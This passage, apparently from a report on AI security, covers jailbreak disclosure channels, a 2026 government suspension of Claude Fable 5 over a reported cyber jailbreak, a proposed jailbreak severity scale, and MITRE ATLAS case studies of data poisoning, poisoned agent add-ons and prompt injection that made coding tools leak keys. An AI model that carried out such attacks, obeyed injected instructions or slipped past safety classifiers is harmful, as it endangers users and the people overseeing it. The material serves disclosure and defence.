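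Both authors write from experience as testers. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, works for OpenAI and for public bodies such as the EU AI Office. They therefore know the channels better than almost anyone, and they have themselves had the disputes with developers over the severity of findings that they complain about. They would also benefit from their proposals, since testers would gain rewards, credit and more freedom to publish, and an organisation like FAR.AI could be paid to check other people's findings. But Gleave has no obvious commercial reason to criticise companies that FAR.AI works with.

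Others dislike the agreements too. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell a company what is wrong with it, perhaps without being paid. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 biology bounty, commenters on the forum Hacker News complained that participants would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their findings. One wrote that the work was exactly in their area but that an NDA was a lot to ask. Nobody knows how many capable people stay away for this reason. Anthropic's most open channel pays nothing, even though, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the company has warned that without legitimate and well-paid channels a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

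### The legal risk of testing

A researcher who finds a jailbreak may already have broken the developer's rules. Usage policies forbid users to seek harmful outputs, and testing a model's safeguards usually means seeking them. Stanford CRFM adds that terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", terms that, read broadly, rule out much ordinary research.

Conventional security deals with this through safe harbour, a promise not to pursue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith and within stated rules. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic promises to take no legal action over research that follows the policy, and reserves the sole right to judge whether the researcher acted in good faith. But the policy excludes adversarial testing of Anthropic's models, while also inviting people to email jailbreaks to the company. A researcher who does so can't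 be sure that the promise covers her. The promise also doesn't mention her account, which Anthropic could close without going to court.

Members of the biology bounties are safer because the company gives them permission to attack its model when it accepts them into the programme. Someone who stumbles on a jailbreak and then applies did the original testing without that permission.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by 34 authors, asks developers to promise safe harbour to anyone doing good-faith research on AI flaws, whether or not the developer selected them. It offers legal wording that companies can adopt, under which a company would refrain from legal action unless there was evidence that the researcher had broken its published rules for testing. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, gives the company sole discretion to decide who acted in good faith. The paper also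 calls for a way to report anonymously and still correspond with the developer while it reproduces and fixes the flaw. An email address does not provide this, and the paper notes that many companies offer nothing else.

A developer's promise binds only that developer. Cohen and Sherrets write in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that their company has supported an exemption from US copyright restrictions for good-faith AI research and has urged the US Justice Department to extend its protections for good-faith security research to AI research. HackerOne makes its money from bug bounties and would gain from a larger supply of testers. The request still makes sense, because a researcher who tests five companies' models would otherwise need five separate promises and would still risk prosecution.

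### A wider category and a standard report

Much of the researcher's trouble arises because the companies' security programmes don't treat a jailbreak as a vulnerability. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues tried to get around this with a broader category, the flaw, which they defined as any surprising behaviour by a model outside what its developer designed it to do, whether or not it breaks security. They call their process for handling flaws coordinated flaw disclosure.

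Cattell and colleagues suggest that the developer first state what its model is for in the model card, a document that many developers already publish to describe a model and its intended uses. Anyone who finds the model behaving otherwise reports this to the developer, which gets time to respond before the public hears of it. An adjudication process then decides whether the report describes a real flaw, so that neither the developer nor the reporter settles the question alone. Valid flaws go on a public list called Common Flaws and Exposures, modelled on CVE.

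One of their examples concerns bias, which the CVE rules exclude. A developer claims that its model treats demographic groups equally, and an independent auditor confirms it. Someone then finds that the model is biased against a group the auditor never examined. People in that group need to know, the developer deserves a chance to correct the model, and the auditor should widen its tests.

The definition also suits jailbreaks well. If the developer states in the model card that the model will not help with biological weapons, the researcher only has to show that it does. But a model with a vague card will have few flaws by this definition, so the process would work much better if someone other than the developer set minimum requirements for the card.

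The March 2025 paper proposes a standard flaw report that identifies the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policies it violates, and adds tags to help the recipient prioritize. For bad outputs, the paper recommends including statistics on how often they appear in response to relevant prompts. A developer that failed to reproduce a jailbreak could then check its result against the reported rate. If the reported success rate were 30%, three failures in a row would happen about a third of the time.

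The paper lists affiliations with 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and its competitor Bugcrowd, but an employee's name on a paper doesn't commit the employer to anything. More than a year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported that Google still considered jailbreak programmes the wrong solution.

### FLARE-AI

On 1 July 2026 some of the same people released FLARE-AI, an open-source website where anyone can report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system and send a single report to everyone it concerns. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes how it works. Avijit Ghosh also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, and Shayne Longpre co-wrote the 2025 paper, so the three projects are best seen as one line of work. The FLARE-AI team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers such as Anthropic and Google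 and the coordinators at CERT and MITRE.

Before building it, the team surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. It found that the systems were hard to find and often unclear in scope. They classified harms in incompatible ways and collected different information, often omitting details the recipient would need to judge urgency. They didn't share reports with one another or give reporters guidance on material that is illegal to possess. Their rules on anonymity and publication varied widely. Zhu and colleagues estimate that someone who wanted to warn a dozen organisations about one flaw might need a day or more to fill in the forms.

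A FLARE-AI report takes eight steps. The researcher first answers three short questions. The site uses her answers to choose the next set of questions, so she doesn't have to know whether she has found a "vulnerability" or an "incident".

In this first step the site also asks about child sexual abuse material, so that it can warn reporters before they upload any. Possessing such material is generally a crime whatever the reason, so a researcher who attached it as evidence could be breaking the law, and so could whoever received it. FLARE-AI does not accept it and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities.

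She then fills in six required fields. Up to 30 optional ones follow, and the site shows only those that fit her earlier answers. This is a sensible compromise, because developers want as much detail as possible but people tend to give up on long forms. It lets a casual user finish quickly and a specialist add what an engineer would need.

The site produces a report in a format that other organisations' software can read. It also suggests recipients based on what she has described, which may include the developers of affected models, coordinators such as CERT and CISA, and public collections such as the AI Incident Database. She can change the list before downloading the report. If the report describes an unfixed biological jailbreak, she should check the list carefully, because an incident database exists to make failures known and each additional recipient makes a leak of the prompt more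 likely.

When FLARE-AI was released, the site could draw up a report and a list of recipients, but it could send the report only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive it. The researcher would have to send it to the others herself. Zhu and colleagues do not name the organisations that had agreed, so it is unclear whether they include CERT/CC, which would be the most useful link because it can follow up with the other recipients. They call the site a demo that is ready for test reports.

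With every connection working, FLARE-AI would spare the researcher the dozen forms, but it still would not settle an argument about severity, pay her, protect her from a developer's lawyers, or oblige xAI to answer.

### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an organisation that would do most of these things. In the short term they want each developer to narrow its NDAs, publish its criteria and run programmes all year for all the most serious kinds of harm. They also want developers to share jailbreak data regularly. In the longer term they would move the work to a clearinghouse that no developer controls.

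The researcher would send her jailbreak to the clearinghouse once, after it had checked who she was. Its staff would grade the jailbreak on a scale drawn up with the developers' help and ask outside specialists whether the model's answers were dangerous. They would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable repair. When the embargo ended, they would help her publish an account under her own name and pay her from a fund the developers contributed to. For each model, they would also publish the jailbreak and repair statistics that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want made public.

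A clearinghouse would fix the worst feature of the present system, which is that a researcher who joins one company's programme may lose the right to warn the others. It would also take the grading away from the company whose reputation is at stake. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's comparison with CERT/CC is encouraging but not exact. CERT/CC mostly holds information that loses its value once users install a patch. A clearinghouse would accumulate working jailbreaks for all the leading models, including some with no complete fix, and possibly the dangerous answers they produced. Criminals and foreign intelligence services would have a strong reason to break into it, so it would need far better security than a university office has.

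Funding is another difficulty, because if developers pay for the bounties, a large developer could threaten to leave when it dislikes a grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want government and industry standards bodies to set a single scale that no individual company controls, which would help with grading but not with funding.

Finally, developers would have to join voluntarily unless a government required it, and the companies least interested in jailbreak reports are the least likely to join. The clearinghouse could still put some pressure on a company that stayed out by recording when it sent the company a report and whether anyone replied, and including this in its figures. The report to xAI in October 2025 became public only because Barton-Cooper chose to write about it.

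## The Claude Fable 5 suspension and the grading of jailbreaks

In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable AI models on sale, because of a jailbreak that researchers had reported privately. Senior officials heard of the jailbreak within two days of the model's release, and a day later nobody could use the model. Anthropic, the model's developer, considered the jailbreak minor, while the administration considered it a threat to national security. They had no common measure of a jailbreak's severity to settle the disagreement, and Anthropic has since drafted one.

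Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that uses the model to find and fix bugs. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anyone who got past all of these safeguards would have had roughly the model that Anthropic thought too dangerous for general release.

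### Who told whom

The jailbreak came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of the first members of Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest reconstruction. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way to get information that could help a cyberattack, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. He added that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading developers' models.

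Herrera and Nolan got the story of this chance remark from people familiar with Amazon, and it is the version most favorable to Amazon. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* describes a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report. At least five other companies, which Axios does not name, called that evening or the next morning. Amazon has confirmed neither version and told reporters only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, would not confirm or deny a newspaper report about Jassy's role, according to S&P Global.

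Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict more seriously. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving details. Someone familiar with Anthropic also told Herrera and Nolan that there had been no earlier warning. A source close to the company told Axios that it had informed the government of the planned release several times and that nobody had objected.

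Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick forbade the company to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which describes a copy that Bloomberg News saw.

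US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

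On Saturday David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, made the administration's case on X, which Tom's Hardware summarises in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had reported the jailbreak, that officials had then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. An unnamed senior official was harsher in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that the administration had lost trust in Anthropic through dealing with it.

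Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down and that the company kept it running until the order came, so Sacks's account is fair on those points. His account of the fix is weaker, because Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new safeguard in 90 minutes. Even if the official who spoke to Axios is right about Friday morning, the company had less than a day.

Other worries may have contributed to the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The news site Semafor reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already gained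 access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon over a separate dispute. Sacks denied that earlier quarrels had anything to do with the order, but Senator Mark Warner questioned the administration's motives in a statement reported by CyberScoop. If the government already had other reasons to restrict the models, a clearer jailbreak report might not have changed its decision.

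### What the jailbreak produced

Outsiders know Amazon's report mainly through Anthropic and the people Anthropic showed it to. On 12 June Anthropic said it had watched a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It said other public models could find them too, without any bypass. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

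By then Anthropic had run its own comparison. It says several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Anthropic concluded from this that the jailbreak had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

Katie Moussouris, a bug-bounty pioneer who also dislikes developers' non-disclosure agreements, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and broadly agreed. She explains in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) that the researchers tested the technique on known vulnerabilities and on code in which they had planted bugs. They reported no new vulnerabilities in real software. She called the government's response an overreaction based on a misreading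 of the report, because defenders need AI models for this kind of work.

Dozens of security experts signed an open letter to the commerce secretary. According to Moussouris, they asked him to lift the controls and re-examine the analysis behind them. The signatories had a stake in the outcome because they wanted the models for their own work, but they also understand better than most people how useful such a finding is to an attacker.

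Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that what Fable 5 produced for Amazon was ordinary, though weaker evidence about what the technique could have produced. Amazon's researchers used known and planted bugs, which is a responsible way to test, but weaker models can also find many such bugs. The government presumably cared more about whether the technique could get Fable 5 to find a bug that only a Mythos-class model can find, and neither Anthropic's comparison nor Moussouris's description of the paper shows whether it could.

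The safeguards had also let through code that exploits a known bug, although Anthropic lists exploit development among the activities that Fable 5 should block. It is on the list because it has a high potential for harm, even though security professionals do it every day. Code that exploits one known bug is a mild example, and Anthropic describes the whole finding as a borderline case of routine defensive work. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and it says that Amazon got past them only within this margin.

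### The return of the models

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think such safeguards are impossible. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, published that month, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Vassilev also led the NIST taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

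The government settled for less, and on 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at over 100 companies and federal agencies. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June after what he described as an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

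Claude Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Resilient Cyber writes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, verified the figure. Anthropic says only that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think so highly of the old safeguards, the case for the recall was weak, but only Anthropic has reported CAISI's opinion.

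The 99% figure is for one technique and is weak evidence about variations on it. Even a low failure rate can matter if someone keeps trying. If 1% of independent attempts got through, a person who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one success. Anthropic also monitors for misuse and might well notice such a person before then.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris complained that "trigger-happy guardrails" stop defenders while attackers carry on.

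### What the parties lacked

In conventional disclosure, the vendor gets something it can reproduce. Anthropic says that by the evening of 12 June the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order, and as far as outsiders can tell, it was right. But at the time, it had to defend its model without knowing whether officials had seen anything else. If the government had sent Amazon's report with a sentence explaining which result alarmed officials, Anthropic's engineers could have run the same test on other models and sent back the results.

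The developer also normally gets time to respond. OpenAI had 90 days to deal with the extraction of training data from ChatGPT, while Anthropic had at most two days before Amazon's chief executive was talking to the treasury secretary. If Herrera and Nolan are right, Amazon told Anthropic first, so requiring finders to tell the developer first would not have changed anything. A useful rule would have had to specify how long the developer gets before the finder goes to a government, and what the government may do in the meantime.

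A government has good reasons to hear early about a jailbreak that makes cyberattacks easier, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want governments and developers to be told at the same time. However, an embargo does not stop an official who knows about the jailbreak from ordering the product off the market. After June 2026, anyone who finds a jailbreak in another company's model knows that reporting it to Washington might lead to such an order. This may deter a cautious finder from telling officials and tempt a competitor to tell them more than they need to know.

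Finally, there was no agreed way to grade a jailbreak. Sacks judged this one by the model behind the safeguards, arguing that a bypass which lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious by definition. Anthropic judged it by the output it had produced, which other models would give to anyone. They could therefore have agreed on every fact and still disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was.

In *The Once And Future Fable #2*, the blogger thezvi thinks Anthropic was probably not wrong about the facts this time, but he expects that some company will one day insist that everything is fine when it is not. A government that waited for that company to agree before acting would make a bad mistake, which is a reason to want a measure that outsiders can apply.

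### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in the first days of July and is working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking, and runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes.

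| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available | 0 if it adds nothing | 4 if it produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | 0 if it works on a single vulnerability | Works on many |
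| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into an attack | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

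The four scores are g, b, w and d. If g = 0, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and scoring stops. Otherwise the grader converts the total, g + b + w + d, into an initial level, and may then raise that level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak produced something dangerous enough to require a response on its own, no fix is expected, or the jailbreak can combine with other known weaknesses into something worse.

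Anthropic intends the levels to be exponential, with each several times as serious as the one below. Adding the scores is reasonable if the axes are exponential too. The harm from a jailbreak depends roughly on how much it helps with each task, multiplied by the number of tasks and the number of people who can obtain it and make it work. If each extra point on an axis represents a doubling, for example, adding points amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. Stopping at zero also makes sense, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does no additional harm however many people use it.

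*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's worked examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a standard database attack that many tutorials explain, is rated CJS-0.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

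In one example, Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking an AI model to find Log4Shell, a real and critical bug in the logging tool Log4j, which many programs rely on. The bug became public in December 2021, and Anthropic grades the jailbreak as if it had happened on different dates.

In the versions set in December 2021, Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found Log4Shell, so the capability gain is large and the jailbreak is severe. The other axes could lower the total score. A technique that found only this bug would score 0 for breadth, and it would score 0 for discoverability if a trusted reporter kept it secret. The right to raise the level is meant for cases like this, since Anthropic's example of when to use it is a novel, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software.

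In the present-day version, every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is 0. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 even if the prompt is public and works the first time. The model behaves the same way in both years, but an attacker can now use a scanner instead.

### Where the scale may mislead

If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, Amazon's jailbreak also has a capability gain of 0 and is CJS-0. Agreeing on the scale beforehand would have helped, because it would have replaced a quarrel over whether the jailbreak was "serious" with a question that a third party such as CAISI could test. But the grade would still have depended on which bugs Amazon chose. A researcher who responsibly tests a technique on old or planted bugs will tend to get a low grade, and may have to make the model find a dangerous new vulnerability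 to get a high one.

As a remedy, an independent tester could keep a private collection of difficult, unpublished bugs and grade each technique by how many of them it gets the model to find. The biology bounties already work somewhat like this, with a fixed set of secret questions. For software, the collection would attract thieves, and the tester would have to replace each bug once its vendor had fixed it.

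The moving baseline is sound as long as it reflects what attackers can obtain. Blocking Fable 5 from finding a bug that a free model finds would only inconvenience defenders. But as other models improve, the same jailbreak of Fable 5 will be graded closer to CJS-0 even if Anthropic fixes nothing. A published level therefore means little without a date and a list of the tools used for comparison.

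A jailbreak's grade also depends heavily on whether a rival's model counts as an available tool when it gives the answer only after a jailbreak. If it does, three developers whose models all have the same weakness could each cite the other two to grade their own jailbreak as trivial. Zou and colleagues' argument that jailbreaks were already in circulation had the same flaw. It would be safer to count only what a tool gives to anyone who asks.

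The JEF score in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* treats transferability in the opposite way. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, uses it to score jailbreaks from 0 to 10. The share of tested vendors that a jailbreak affects counts for 25% of the score, and the share of tested models counts for 15%. The rest depends on how flexible the technique is across subjects and how dangerous the outputs are. If the test covers ten models from five vendors, a jailbreak that works on all of them gets the full 4 points for transfer. One that works on only two models, both from the same vendor, gets 10 × (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.2), or 0.8.

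None of the four CJS axes measures how many vendors a jailbreak affects. This matters little to an engineer at Anthropic deciding what to fix first, but a coordinator would need to know it before almost anything else, because it determines whom to warn.

The discoverability axis raises a harder problem. The same jailbreak scores 0 on this axis if a trusted researcher reports it and keeps it secret, and gets the full score if she posts it online. The higher score correctly reflects the greater danger, since more attackers will have the technique, but it creates an awkward incentive. Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how it responds, so the researcher who behaves best may wait longest for a fix. One who feels ignored can raise the priority of her finding by publishing it, as Bugtraq's users found in the 1990s.

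A score of 0 for secrecy also assumes that nobody else will find the jailbreak. The rubric partly allows for this by giving full marks to techniques that are very easy to find, but the duplicate reports that maintainers kept receiving in 2026 suggest that other people may find the harder ones too. Developers could avoid both problems by giving each finding two levels, one for the present and one for after the technique leaks, and planning repairs around the second.

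Anthropic's rule against lowering the level gives limited protection against developers who play down their own failures, because it restrains only the last step. The developer also chooses the four scores, and one that wants a low grade can find a capability gain of 0 and stop there. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors maintaining their own vulnerability scores, and would prefer to move the work to a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. OWASP is already developing AIVSS, a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber's writer is a founding member of that project and admits to being biased. The argument still holds, because in June Anthropic would have been grading whether its own product should stay on sale.

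Resilient Cyber also points out that the scale leaves out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can act by itself on a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. This omission matters less for Fable 5's safeguards, which exist to stop users from attacking other people, than for companies that build products on the model. Those companies would have to add the context themselves, and Resilient Cyber expects most won't, judging by their record with CVSS.

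At the end of November 2026, Anthropic still described the scale on its page as an early draft. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to write it, but that doesn't oblige them to use it to grade jailbreaks of their own models. Anthropic does not name OpenAI among the partners. A grade that only one company uses would be of limited help to an official comparing two companies' models.

### Anthropic's promises to the government

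The government attached conditions when it lifted the controls. According to DW's account of Lutnick's letter of 30 June, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

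Anthropic's own announcement that day is more specific. The company says that when it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will quickly investigate, notify "appropriate government counterparts", and give them the new safeguards it builds in response so that they can test these independently. It will also share its threat-intelligence reports with them before publication and take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse created by an executive order of 2 June. Before releasing a model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will let government partners test the model and its safeguards. It is also creating a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class.

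These promises would have prevented some of what went wrong in June. Officials who had already tested Fable 5's safeguards and had a named contact at Anthropic would have been better placed to judge Amazon's report. But the announcement includes no deadline for notifying the government and no definition of "significant". The CJS scale could supply the definition, for instance by making every finding at CJS-2 or above reportable. Anthropic's own grades would then determine what it reports to the government, a few months after a report to the government had led to the suspension of its best product for almost three weeks. It would have a reason to grade low, although it would risk a new licence requirement if it were caught.

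A researcher who sends Anthropic a serious jailbreak should now expect the US government to learn of it. OpenAI and Google may not hear of it, because Anthropic made no similar promise in the announcement to warn other developers whose models might have the same weakness.

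## MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI

A company that builds on somebody else's model may never hear about privately reported attacks, but it can study published ones. The MITRE Corporation, which also manages the CVE list, collects many of these in a free catalogue called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). Unlike a CVE number, which identifies a weakness in one product, ATLAS describes the steps attackers take, so people who run a different product can check whether the same steps would work on theirs.

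### How the catalogue works

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and got its own website in June 2021. At that point it listed 30 techniques and 13 case studies, according to MITRE (2021).

A tactic in ATLAS is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system or stealing data from it. A technique is a way of achieving that goal. The catalogue also contains mitigations, which are defences, and case studies, each of which lists the techniques used in one attack in the order they were used.

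In the July 2026 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), 14 of the 16 tactics have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. Attackers first need some access to a model, though using a product that contains it may be enough. They then prepare the attack, for instance by training a copy of the model to practise on, as the researchers who evaded Proofpoint's filter did. Defenders have trouble stopping this preparation because attackers can do some of it on their own machines.

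The catalogue has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in September 2025. A copy of MITRE's May 2026 data (MITRE, 2026) lists 101 techniques, and by July the numbering had reached 37 for mitigations and 68 for case studies. Much of the new material came from Secure AI, a project that MITRE started in 2024 with companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Verizon. The project also moved ATLAS to monthly releases, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026).

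Many of the additions concern AI agents, models that can use tools such as email or a command line. The security company Zenity helped write the first agent techniques, and describes attackers who use an agent's own tools to harm its owner by making it send emails, alter documents or update customer records. In October 2025 MITRE added the tactic Lateral Movement, which covers moving from one system to another, and noted that agents are attractive targets because they often have more permissions than an ordinary user. It also added eight mitigations for agents in October and November 2025.

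MITRE can now add attacks to ATLAS within days, but it doesn't always do so. In the ten days to 3 February 2026, security researchers demonstrated four attacks on OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. In one, a researcher published a poisoned add-on, and 16 people downloaded and ran it within eight hours. He used his access only to warn them. MITRE wrote up all four attacks on 6 February. EchoLeak, one of the best-known attacks on an AI product, entered the catalogue on 30 June 2026, about a year after Microsoft published its advisory. A defender who relied on ATLAS alone would not have learned of it until then.

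### The poisoning of VirusTotal

One of the oldest case studies covers the attack on the malware-sharing service VirusTotal that the NIST taxonomy also mentions. Researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family, and found that many samples had arrived on the platform within a short time. The samples' code was 74% to 98% similar and they all had the same compile time, so the researchers concluded that somebody had made them from a single original file. MITRE dates the attack to 2020 and divides it into four steps.

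| Step | What the attacker did | Tactic in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obtained an existing tool that rewrites a program's code | Resource Development |
| 2 | Made many variants of one ransomware sample | AI Attack Staging |
| 3 | Uploaded the variants to the sharing platform | Initial Access |
| 4 | Thereby poisoned the data from which detection models learn to recognise this ransomware | Persistence |

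The last step counts as Persistence because poisoned data stays in place after the attacker has gone. Most of the variants would not run, but several security companies still began to classify them as ransomware. A detector trained on such broken files may raise false alarms about harmless programs, or give too much weight to features that working ransomware doesn't need.

It is unclear how much harm this did. MITRE lists the attacker as unknown, cites no references, and includes no step under Impact, its tactic for damage. The attacker may have been targeting the detectors or just trying out a tool. The case shows that a stranger could put misleading samples into a pool that many defenders trusted, but it is weak evidence that any defender missed an attack as a result.

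Lan, Demetrio and colleagues developed a more deliberate version of the idea, planting tiny malicious patterns in harmless programs so that antivirus engines would label the programs malicious. A malware detector trained on those shared labels then learns the same mistakes.

A sharing service receives more attack samples if it accepts them from more people, but each extra contributor could also submit bad ones. AI developers would face the same problem if they pooled jailbreak prompts to train their filters. Someone could submit ordinary chemistry questions labelled as jailbreaks, and every participating developer's model might begin to refuse students' chemistry questions. An ISAC reduces this risk by knowing who its members are. ATLAS is less exposed because people read a case study before they act on it, while a detector may learn from shared samples automatically.

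### What a defender can do with an entry

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) also has an entry for the VirusTotal case. AVID (2023) took the case from ATLAS and added its own labels, such as "Ingest Poisoning" for the type of attack and data preparation for the stage at which it happened. These labels would help a researcher find similar cases. An analyst at another malware service who wanted to check whether the same files had reached her own collection would need the files' fingerprints, which neither catalogue provides.

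The AI Incident Database is broader, since it covers harm from AI systems whether or not anybody attacked them. All three collections include Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2016 and that learned from its conversations. Users coordinated to feed it abusive language, which it began to repeat to other people, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours. A chatbot that became abusive without such a campaign would belong in the AI Incident Database but not in ATLAS. The ATLAS entry is more useful to someone who runs a chatbot, because it identifies the weakness as letting strangers' messages become training data.

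ATLAS is most useful when an attack passes through ordinary software. In July 2025 somebody slipped malicious instructions into an extension for Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. Amazon shipped them in version 1.84.0 and removed them in 1.85.0, so users can check which version they have installed. In another case, somebody published a package disguised as a tool for connecting AI agents to the email service Postmark. It worked properly until it became popular, and then a new version began copying every email to the attacker. A company can search its machines for the package by name, as it would for any other indicator of compromise.

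Some entries also record how disclosure went. On 29 April 2026, Microsoft's researchers told Anthropic through HackerOne that a tool for running Claude inside projects on the code-hosting site GitHub could be tricked into revealing secret keys. Anthropic fixed the flaw six days later, far faster than Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak. This was probably partly because Anthropic could block the tool from reading certain sensitive files and didn't have to train the model to resist every malicious instruction.

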